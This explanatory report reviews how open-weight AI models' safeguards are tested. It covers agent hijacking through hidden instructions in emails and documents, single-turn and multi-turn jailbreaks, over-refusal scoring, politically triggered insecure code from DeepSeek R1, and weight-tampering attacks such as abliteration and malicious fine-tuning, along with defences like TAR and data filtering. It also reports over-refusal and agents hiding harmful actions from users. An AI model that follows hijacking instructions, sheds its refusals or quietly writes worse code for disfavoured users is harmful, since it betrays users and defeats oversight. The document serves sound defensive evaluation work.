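CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with HijackEval, its private set of hijacking tests in a simulated office. The attacker has four possible goals and can hide instructions in an email, a calendar entry or a document. For each model, goal and hiding place, CAISI tries 31 public attacks on a development set of scenarios, then measures the best one's success on a separate test set. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

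But developers can also read public attacks, and may have trained their models against them. CAISI therefore also uses an automated red-teaming system to search, over several rounds, for attacks tailored to each model. It found that GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for more rounds than the other open-weight models it evaluated, but for fewer than the closed American models. This test is tougher but much narrower, since it used only one malicious task, one hiding place and five runs of the search. CAISI concluded only that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models, which seems about right.

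GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. CAISI's private cyber set contains 30 requests with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, on topics such as sabotage and evading defences. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It answered more of the sensitive biological questions than the American models did, but fewer than the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

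On ten ExploitBench tasks, by contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused to work on a browser exploit, probably because it learned in training to react to stated bad intentions. CAISI wrote malicious purposes into its 30 requests because many cyber tasks are dual-use, meaning that attackers and defenders both do them. ExploitBench gives the model a flaw and a technical goal but no victim or criminal motive, and a security team checking whether a flaw is dangerous might ask for the same thing. An attacker can leave out the motive too, so the refusal rate on overtly malicious requests is weak evidence of whether the model will help with an actual attack.

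Training a model to refuse all exploit work would also hamper defenders, as the safeguards on closed models hampered Hugging Face's investigators.

### Refusing at first and complying later

DeepSeek V4-Pro is an even clearer example of how little direct requests can reveal. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report that it refused every direct harmful request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. With three different jailbreaks, it complied 98 to 100 percent of the time in every area. The attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work. The quickest used a published jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model without any changes. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, whereas jailbreaks had often made GLM-5.2 less informative.

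GLM-5.2's good result may not carry over to its successor. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic found relatively simple techniques could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards. This does not contradict CAISI's result, because CAISI tested the older model and tested its refusals only with public jailbreaks. But it suggests that buyers should not assume a new version is as robust as the last one.

Most of these jailbreak tests use a single message. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a Cisco study, also tested longer conversations. The team sent 1,024 single prompts to each of eight open-weight models and ran 499 automated conversations, usually of five to ten turns. In the conversations, an attacking model pursued harmful goals and adapted to each reply, for example by starting with innocent questions or splitting a request into parts. The average success rate was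 13 percent for single prompts and 64 percent for conversations. Conversational attacks succeeded 93 percent of the time against Mistral Large-2, 87 percent against Llama 3.3, 80 percent against DeepSeek V3.1, 40 percent against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 26 percent against Google's Gemma 3.

Cisco describes this as a two- to tenfold increase, but its own table shows increases from 1.7-fold for Gemma to 8.5-fold for Microsoft's Phi-4. Cisco used different sets of goals for the single prompts and the conversations, so the two results aren't directly comparable. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, both conducted the attacks and judged whether they had worked, and Cisco warns of false positives and negatives. Chang and colleagues credit Google's safety work for Gemma's low score, but the version they tested has only about a billion parameters and may sometimes have been too weak to give a harmful answer.

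Cisco also has a commercial interest. It used its own security product for the tests, drew the single prompts from a private database and states that the findings should inform readers about the value of professional AI security products. Its broad finding that persistence helps attackers is still believable, since the same was true in CAISI's experiments. But Cisco tested no closed models, so its study cannot show that open-weight models are more vulnerable than closed ones in long conversations.

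### The cost of refusing too much

A model could get a perfect safeguard score by refusing everything, including legitimate questions from doctors, teachers and emergency planners. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, therefore measures both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. Experienced red teamers wrote 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity, each paired with a harmless prompt. For example, a request for help planning a modern version of a famous robbery is paired with one that asks only about the history.

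For each adversarial prompt, the experts also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contains specific, usable help. Three AI judges answer each question by majority vote, and the percentage of "yes" answers is the risk score for that prompt. The model's overall risk score is the average across all 500 adversarial prompts. Its over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts it declines. Lower scores are better on both measures.

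| Model | Weights | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | open | 78.1 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 66.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | open | 60.6 | 1.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | open | 60.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | open | 47.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | open | 22.7 | 5.0 |
| o1 | closed | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | 14.1 | 21.8 |

DeepSeek R1 had the highest risk score of the 26 models, but the scores of open and closed models overlap. The larger Llama 3.1 scored about as well as OpenAI's o1, and Gemini did worse than most of the open models. Publishing a model's weights does not in itself make it easier to jailbreak, and how its developer trained it probably matters more.

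When Knight and colleagues took the most harmful answer that any of the models gave to each prompt, as an attacker could, the risk score rose to 89. One developer's careful training therefore gives limited protection while models with weaker safeguards remain available.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their ranking is now mainly historical. The prompts are also single messages, leave out hacking, and come from red teamers without the specialist knowledge a real weapons-maker would have. The AI judges agreed with human ones about 89 percent of the time. Language may also affect how well models resist manipulation. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) has 1,235 adversarial tasks that vary the language (English or Korean) and the setting (American or Korean) so that researchers can separate the two effects.

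### Political censorship

A model can also mislead its users without an attacker. NIST reports that in CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims that match the Chinese Communist Party's position four times as often as American models did. The rates were low, though, at 5 percent of DeepSeek V3.1's English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models, according to TechRepublic.

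In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions, so its scores cannot be compared with the earlier ones. Its answers agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Testing a Chinese model only in English could therefore miss most of its censorship.

Some of this censorship is probably deliberate. Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so developers have a strong reason to train their models to comply. Chinese-language training data, which the state already censors, could also produce part of the effect without developers intending it. Both explanations fit Kimi K2 Thinking, which was most censored in Chinese. A campaign to influence foreigners would more likely appear in English, Spanish and Arabic, where the model was least censored.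 These results are therefore poor evidence of such a campaign, though they don't rule one out in another model.

Censorship can also depend on where a model runs. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek R1's answers differed markedly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but answers from the copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. On sensitive American topics, neither copy's answers differed markedly from the group's. Amazon's settings or changes to its copy might explain the difference between the copies. A buyer therefore needs to test the copy it will use.

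### Politics and insecure code

The American security company CrowdStrike found that political subjects could also affect the security of code written by DeepSeek R1. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), it gave the model 50 programming tasks with 121 different descriptions of the customer, all irrelevant to the task, and ran each combination five times. With no description, 19 percent of the answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2 percent when the description said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

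Each description accounts for 250 answers, so the Tibet result means 68 vulnerable answers where the normal rate would produce about 48. A difference that large would be fairly unusual by chance in a single comparison, but a few would be expected across 120 comparisons even if the descriptions had no effect. CrowdStrike calls its results statistically significant but does not mention correcting for the number of comparisons. The AI judge that rated the code also made mistakes, disagreeing with a human on 9 percent of a small sample. The most convincing evidence is that the effect appeared for several related subjects, though its exact size for Tibet is much less certain.

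DeepSeek R1's refusals were easier to see. It declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. In some of these cases, it produced a detailed plan for the task in its visible reasoning and then refused. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, without DeepSeek's app or API, so the behaviour must come from the model.

The insecure code resembles a backdoor, since certain words make the output worse, but CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write it. Political training may have taught the model to associate some groups with bad things, and those associations may then have affected its code. Researchers call this unintended spread emergent misalignment, but CrowdStrike did not test that explanation. The weak effect is evidence against deliberate sabotage, because most code for the Tibetan customer had no serious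 flaws and some code was flawed without any trigger. The motive would matter little to a Uyghur group relying on the software. Political bias is also not confined to China. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses the finding alongside Elon Musk's model.

### Are government comparisons partial?

Critics have good reason to ask whether an American agency can fairly assess Chinese competitors. President Trump told CAISI in his AI Action Plan to evaluate leading Chinese models. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results, he declared that "American AI dominates" and said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The tests do not support so broad a claim, because CAISI found particular weaknesses in three models, and a weak French or American model would expose its users to the same hijacking attacks.

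*the demonization of deepseek*, a critical essay, objects that CAISI found no malicious behaviour and did not compare DeepSeek with older American models. Both objections have some merit. Tailored attacks had hijacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81 percent of the time only months earlier, and Llama and Mistral did worse than DeepSeek in Cisco's conversations. The essay plausibly attributes DeepSeek's weakness to lower spending on safety training. CAISI's comparison was still useful to a company choosing a model in September 2025, which needed to know how DeepSeek compared with current alternatives.

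DeepSeek's own technical papers support the main finding. They report a jailbreak rate up to three times higher than those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*

CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers, including GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking and Kimi K2 Thinking's low censorship in English. In 2025, it found DeepSeek more expensive to use than a comparable American model, but the following spring it found DeepSeek's new V4-Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It had also committed to a set of capability benchmarks before seeing the results, which made it harder to pick ones that favoured American models. This doesn't prove that CAISI is impartial, but it suggests that CAISI isn't simply trying to make Chinese models look bad.

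Different safeguard settings can also make comparisons unfair. In the GLM-5.2 report, the American models ran with the system-level safeguards that ordinary customers get, while the Chinese models ran without any added protection, as they would on a user's own computer. This fairly compares what each user gets, but not how well each company trained its model, because a separate classifier may have blocked requests that the American model itself would have answered. Developers may also add protection to their APIs. Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's API, so their jailbreaks got past any such protection as well as the model's own training.

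The contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed is a better check on national bias, since participants did not know which models they were attacking. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, including ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. They had to make an agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, hide it from the user. Every model failed at least once. Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed American model, at 8.5 percent, and least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 percent. The exact ranking should be treated with caution, because American developers helped design the scenarios and some models, though not Gemini, had their reasoning mode switched off.

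Attacks also transferred unevenly between models in a way that did not depend on nationality. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen but failed against every closed model.

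Outsiders can repeat only some of this work. CAISI keeps HijackEval and its safeguard questions private, which stops developers from training on them but also prevents other countries from checking its scores. It has, however, released its improvements to AgentDojo. Anyone can run the 500 public FORTRESS prompts with the software described in Inspect Evals' *FORTRESS*, but Knight and colleagues keep another 510 private. The contest's organisers published their testing software but shared most of the successful attacks only with the developers and the British and American institutes. They also planned to repeat the contest regularly with new scenarios, because fixed tests go out of date. By August 2026 they had held several more rounds, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection.

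## How do testers attack a model whose weights anyone can change?

Testers do what an attacker with the downloaded weights could do. They retrain or edit the model until it stops refusing, and sometimes also teach it dangerous skills. Then they measure how much harmful help it gives and how much of its ability remains. In TamperBench, a 2026 comparison, at least one such attack succeeded against each of the 21 models, so it is more useful to know what an attack requires and what it yields than whether one can succeed. Small changes in a test can alter both findings.

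### Why prompt tests find only a lower bound

A prompt test can prove that a model will do something harmful, but it cannot prove that the model won't. If h(p) is the harm in a model's answer to prompt p, and testers try a set of prompts T, then

max h(p) over T ≤ max h(p) over all possible prompts.

Testers cannot find a model's worst answer by trying every prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. Open-weight models are even harder to test exhaustively, because every change to the weights produces a new model with its own worst answer.

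Che and colleagues measured how much prompt tests miss. They used eight "unlearning" methods to try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The team saved each method's model at eight points in training and added one public model, for a total of 65. They attacked each model with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, and measured the results on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Guessing scores 25 percent, and the original Llama scored 70. The model from the most successful unlearning method scored 26 percent, and only 28 percent after the best prompt attack, so testers using prompts alone would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. After the best tampering attack, it scored 66 percent.

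Tampering also gave a cautious estimate of how much knowledge unseen prompt attacks could recover. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. In a harder check, team members from the UK AI Security Institute used a prompt attack that they kept secret from the others, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Tampering is therefore useful for testing closed models too, as a harsher test than the attacks they are expected to face. But the five exceptions show that it does not give a guaranteed upper limit on what prompt attacks can recover. All 65 models also come from one fairly small parent model, so the figures may not hold for others.

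Testers still need to try prompt attacks on models whose weights anyone can change, because testing only against retraining may miss easier attacks. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested models that had safeguards against harmful fine-tuning, using well-known attacks that need no fine-tuning. Success rates rose from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent.

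### The main classes of tampering

| Class | What the attacker changes | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious fine-tuning | The weights, by training on harmful requests with compliant answers | Harmful examples, computing power, some skill |
| Jailbreak-tuning | The weights, by training on harmful examples that also contain a jailbreak | The same |
| Benign fine-tuning | The weights, by ordinary training that weakens refusals as a side effect | Harmless data, and no bad intent |
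| Abliteration | The weights, by suppressing an internal pattern linked to refusal | Little computing power and no training |
| Pruning, quantisation, merging | The weights, by removing some, rounding them or mixing in another model's | Standard tools |
| Activation attacks | The model's internal activity as it runs, leaving the stored weights alone | Control of the computer that runs the model |

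Fine-tuning can adjust all of a model's weights or only a small set of added ones. The best-known method of the second kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), needs far fewer computing resources.

Most research concentrates on fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have not yet properly tested tamper-resistant training methods against pruning, merging and several other changes. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper, calls resistance to harmful fine-tuning an incomplete measure, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources. A test that covers one class of attack is therefore weak evidence of resistance to the others.

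### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI attacked gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. OpenAI assumed a technically skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Those resources are far beyond an ordinary criminal's and closer to those of a state agency or a well-funded company.

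The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. To remove refusals, they rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The model then refused almost none of these requests and kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA.

They then tried to make the model better at biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it public and internal datasets, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. Assembling some of this material took more expertise than a novice would have. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles with a command line and a browser, and blocked websites that contained solutions.

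OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A modified gpt-oss that was less capable than o3 would therefore also be below that level.

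In biology, the extra training helped considerably, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four benchmarks and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, but its lead on most benchmarks was small or within the margin of error. It fell short of human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols.

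SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, worked with OpenAI on four more biology tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. These results are less reassuring than those from OpenAI's own benchmarks, where the model mostly scored below o3.

The training did little to improve the model's hacking. Its small gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and o3 remained ahead. None of the models completed any of OpenAI's five cyber ranges without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused a hacking task in these tests, so removing refusals didn't help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the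 professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but it would hardly be practical on a live network.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. This finding contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

### What the gpt-oss study left out

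OpenAI did not fine-tune the competing open-weight models, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which is the safer way to err when judging marginal risk.

Other gaps in the testing could have led the team to underestimate the danger. The training data were limited and included no real-world examples of previously unknown software flaws. The tools around the model were simple. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of the original training data, and the team did not try putting it back. The team also did not train the model for self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from a dangerous level. Most of the biology benchmarks used harmless stand-ins for difficult steps in making a weapon.

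Comparing a release with existing models can also miss gradual increases in risk. Each new model may add only a little risk to the one before, while a series of releases takes open-weight models past a dangerous threshold. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

Outsiders had a limited role. SecureBio took part in the biology tests, and the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang gave feedback. OpenAI still made the decision under its own framework, the arrangement that Özcan and colleagues criticised.

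Even so, few developers had published comparable tests. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language model families released between January and October 2025, and only OpenAI's reported tampering tests. Other developers may have run them without publishing the results. The gpt-oss results on hacking have also become dated quickly, because an attacker who repeated the exercise with GLM-5.3 would start with a model that can already build browser exploits.

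### Why refusals hide more in larger models

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how the danger from removing refusals changes with a model's size. They used a simple score:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy.

The compliance rate is the share of dangerous questions that the model answers. Accuracy is its score on WMDP, whose questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The "safety gap" is the score without safeguards minus the score with them.

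The team tested Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from about 55 to 85 percent. The intact models typically complied with fewer than 5 percent of dangerous biology requests. After abliteration, or fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, compliance reached as much as 95 percent, with little effect on accuracy. Multiplying compliance by accuracy, the smallest model would score 0.52 at 95 percent compliance and the largest 0.81. At 5 percent compliance, both would score below 0.05. Tests of the intact models would therefore miss nearly all of the increase in danger with size. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models followed the same pattern.

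The score is only a proxy, because a model may not answer dangerous open-ended questions as accurately as harmless multiple-choice ones. Fine-tuning may also damage a model in ways that multiple-choice tests don't detect. On open-ended trivia questions, fine-tuning typically lowered answer quality by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Abliteration had almost no effect on quality.

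### TamperBench

An attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) includes both conditions in its score. Its main experiment applied nine attacks to 21 models with up to about 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 with added defences. For each attack on each model, software tried 40 combinations of settings to find the most damaging.

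An automated grader called StrongREJECT rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether they were compliant, specific and convincing. The team measured remaining skill with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. If H(s) is the harm score and M(s) the MMLU-Pro score after an attack with settings s, and M₀ is the model's MMLU-Pro score before the attack, the reported result is

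max H(s), subject to M(s) ≥ 0.9 × M₀.

A model that scored 50 percent before the attack must still score at least 45 percent for the attack to count. Without this condition, the search may pick a model that complies with every request but can do very little. When the team dropped the condition, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B from one attack scored 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, down from 59.

With the condition in place, the worst attack on each model still produced a harm score above 0.74. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most effective attack. One form of it ranked first for 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84, compared with 0.81 to 0.82 for ordinary malicious fine-tuning. Benign fine-tuning also raised harm scores. Larger models were no safer in a smaller trial, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and Qwen3-32B reached 0.88.

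The team also applied seven defences to each of three models, and none came out clearly ahead:

- TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) did slightly better than most. It lowered average harm under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models.
- Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left average harm within 0.04 of the undefended level on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.
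- CTRL and T-Vaccine ruined the Llama models, whose MMLU-Pro scores fell from 38–46 percent to 7–9 percent, and harm scores after an attack were still at least 0.70.

A low harm score can mean that the defence has damaged the model. One of the five ready-made defended models, which used TAR, had a worst harm score 0.12 lower than ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct's. But it scored only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45 percent for the ordinary model. The 10 percent limit does not account for this damage, because it counts only the skill lost during the attack. Testers also need to report the skill lost to the defence itself.

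The ranking also depends on the strength of the attack. The team tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 percent harmful data. After they tuned Booster against it, the harm score on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every version of the two defences in this experiment scored at least 0.82. Booster might therefore protect against a customer's carelessly assembled training data, but not against someone trying to remove the safeguards.

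TamperBench uses StrongREJECT, which measures whether an answer is convincing but not whether its instructions would work. Its main comparison also covers only defences based on refusal, leaving out models that were never trained on the dangerous material.

### How a weak defence can look durable

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested two defences, TAR and RepNoise, that had looked strong in their inventors' experiments. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) had described TAR as the first method to prove robust under their red-teaming, which covered 28 variants of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues mostly used the kinds of attack that the inventors had said their defences could withstand, with small details changed.

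The first detail was the order of the training examples, which RepNoise's inventors had always kept the same. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights), the most successful of the five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

Testers also repeated three attacks on TAR, a safeguard meant to keep a model's WMDP-Bio score close to the 25 percent expected from random guessing. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45 percent. Over five runs, the best result for each attack was above 60 percent, close to the unprotected model's score. An attacker can run an attack five times and keep the best result, so one failed run is weak evidence that a safeguard works.

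Attacks generally became more reliable when the team replaced the inventors' training program with a widely used one from Hugging Face. TAR seemed to work largely by making the first few training steps unstable, and a gentler start to training avoided this instability.

Even the format of the questions changed the result. A model trained with an early version of TAR scored about 25 percent on the standard WMDP-Bio test, as if it had forgotten the material. When the team put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format and read the full answers, the model scored over 45 percent without any tampering. Later, fine-tuning a model trained with a newer version on data that contained none of this material restored much of the knowledge, so TAR had probably hidden it instead of erasing it.

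As in jailbreak tests, an average can hide the attack that matters most. The TAR paper itself reported that LoRA fine-tuning broke the method, but only two of the 28 attack variants used LoRA, and the main results averaged all 28.

The defences may still hinder some attackers or prevent accidents. But these results are a reason to distrust a claim that a defence is durable until somebody other than its inventor has tried to break it.

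### What a tampering report should state

Qi and colleagues compare a good safeguard claim to the rating of a burglary-resistant safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't promise that nobody can open the safe. A report on tampering needs similar limits, and should state:

- the attacker's budget, skills and tools, and the classes of tampering that the testers tried
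- the number and type of training examples, and how hard they would be to obtain
- the number of training steps and the cost of each
- every combination of settings tried, how often the testers repeated each one, and the worst result as well as the average
- the skill that remained, on open-ended tasks as well as multiple-choice questions
- the results for the intact model and for comparison models under the same attacks

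*TamperTest*, another 2026 testing framework, tracks a model's safety and skill throughout fine-tuning, which can show when a safeguard fails as well as whether it has failed by the end.

The number of fine-tuning steps a defence survives can be misleading on its own, because even 10,000 steps can be cheap to run. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that one test of that length on a small model probably cost about $200. The attacker in OpenAI's study could spend at least 5,000 times as much. Casper and colleagues add that it is unclear whether obtaining the training data would be a serious obstacle. Researchers also don't know how the number of steps needed to break a safeguard changes as models grow.

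To see why a common budget matters, suppose an attacker has $2,000 to spend on either of two models. A run succeeds if it removes the model's refusals and preserves at least 90 percent of its skill.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one fine-tuning run | $50 | $500 |
| Runs the attacker can afford | 40 | 4 |
| Chance that a run succeeds | 5% | 30% |
| Chance of at least one success | 87% | 76% |
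| Accuracy on dangerous-knowledge questions after a success | 60% | 85% |

The attacker is more likely to break Model A than Model B, because runs on Model A are cheaper and the budget covers 40 of them, compared with four on Model B: 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87, compared with 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76. This holds even though a single run is six times as likely to succeed against Model B. With only $200, the attacker would have a 19 percent chance against Model A and could not afford a single run on Model B. With $10,000, the attacker would almost certainly break both, and Model B would then be the more dangerous release because it contains more knowledge. These figures assume that the runs are independent. An attacker who used the results of failed runs to choose later ones, as TamperBench's search does, would need fewer runs.

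## Can safeguards be built that survive modification?

Safeguards can be built to survive some modification. Developers can leave hazardous biology out of a model's training data, and in the most thorough public experiment, models trained this way withstood 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning. Safeguards added to a finished model have usually failed within a few hundred steps. But the best results come from small models and cover only biological knowledge, and there is little evidence that the same approach can stop a model from learning to hack. These limits restrict what a security baseline can require, because developers must be able to meet it.

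### Leaving knowledge out or locking it away

One strategy, pretraining data filtering, removes dangerous material before the model trains on it. The other modifies a model that has already learned the material. Unlearning trains the model to lose that knowledge, and tamper-resistant training tries to make the knowledge hard to restore.

The second strategy is much cheaper because it works on an existing model, but further training rarely erases what a model has learned. Earlier research found that fine-tuning typically covers a model's abilities with a thin "wrapper" that more fine-tuning can quickly remove. By contrast, an attacker has to teach the material to a model that never learned it.

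### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering by training several models from scratch with the same design but different data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens.

The filter had two stages. First, software searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another AI model had drawn up from about 24,000 scientific documents related to biological threats. More than 90 percent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small language model then classified the rest by whether they were about hazardous biology or only used similar words. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, and the second stage used an estimated 0.83 percent of the computation needed to train a model.

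The team chose to remove too much rather than too little. The strictest version of its filter skipped the second stage and dropped every document the blocklist flagged, about 8 percent of the main training set, including many harmless ones.

The team first had to repair WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test it used to measure what the models had learned, because always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, well above chance. The team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no loss of common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology, though it cautioned that filtering might have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

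The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of threat-related biology text, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. They also withstood fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material.

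Filtering failed when the attacker supplied the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

This matters because AI agents can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the text is that easy to find, a person could read it without the model. That is only partly reassuring, since novices may not know what to look for or how to use what they find. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search engine would still be less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered one. Casper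 and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

### Does filtering work in larger models?

The Deep Ignorance models were weak by the standards of 2025 and had no chat training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters.

Smaller experiments suggest that filtering works better on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As model size increased, the filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones on the excluded subjects but stayed close on everything else. They tentatively suggest that a small model gains mostly general language skill from any text, so it loses little when one subject is missing, while a larger model learns more that is specific to the subject. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein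 Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result from Rathi and Radford for models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

gpt-oss is a much larger test, and there filtering had no visible effect. OpenAI reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o, and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with OpenAI's closed o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data had not been halved in this way. They trained both to stop refusing, and gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

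There are several possible reasons for the difference from Deep Ignorance:

- **Halving is not removal.** A large model may learn a fact from half as many documents. Casper and colleagues note that nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.
- **The comparison was looser.** O'Brien's team trained matching models that differed only in their data. gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products, and a modest effect could disappear among their other differences.
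- **The tests measured different things.** Several of OpenAI's biology tests involve troubleshooting and planning, which depend on reasoning as well as on remembered facts.

OpenAI interpreted the result to mean that filtering had brought no easy gains, but that an attacker might not gain much from putting the biology data back. The second point is speculative because the team didn't test it. The result is best read as evidence against light filtering, and it leaves open whether strict filtering would work at that size. Other developers' experience is of little help, because O'Brien's team found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering their data but none had said precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

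### TAR and the trouble with unlearning

TAR, from 2024, was the best-known attempt to protect a finished model. It rehearses the attack during training. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, then repeats these steps 750 times:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how much the attacked copy has recovered.
3. Adjust the original model's weights so that the same attack would recover less.
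4. At the same time, correct any damage to the model's performance on harmless text.
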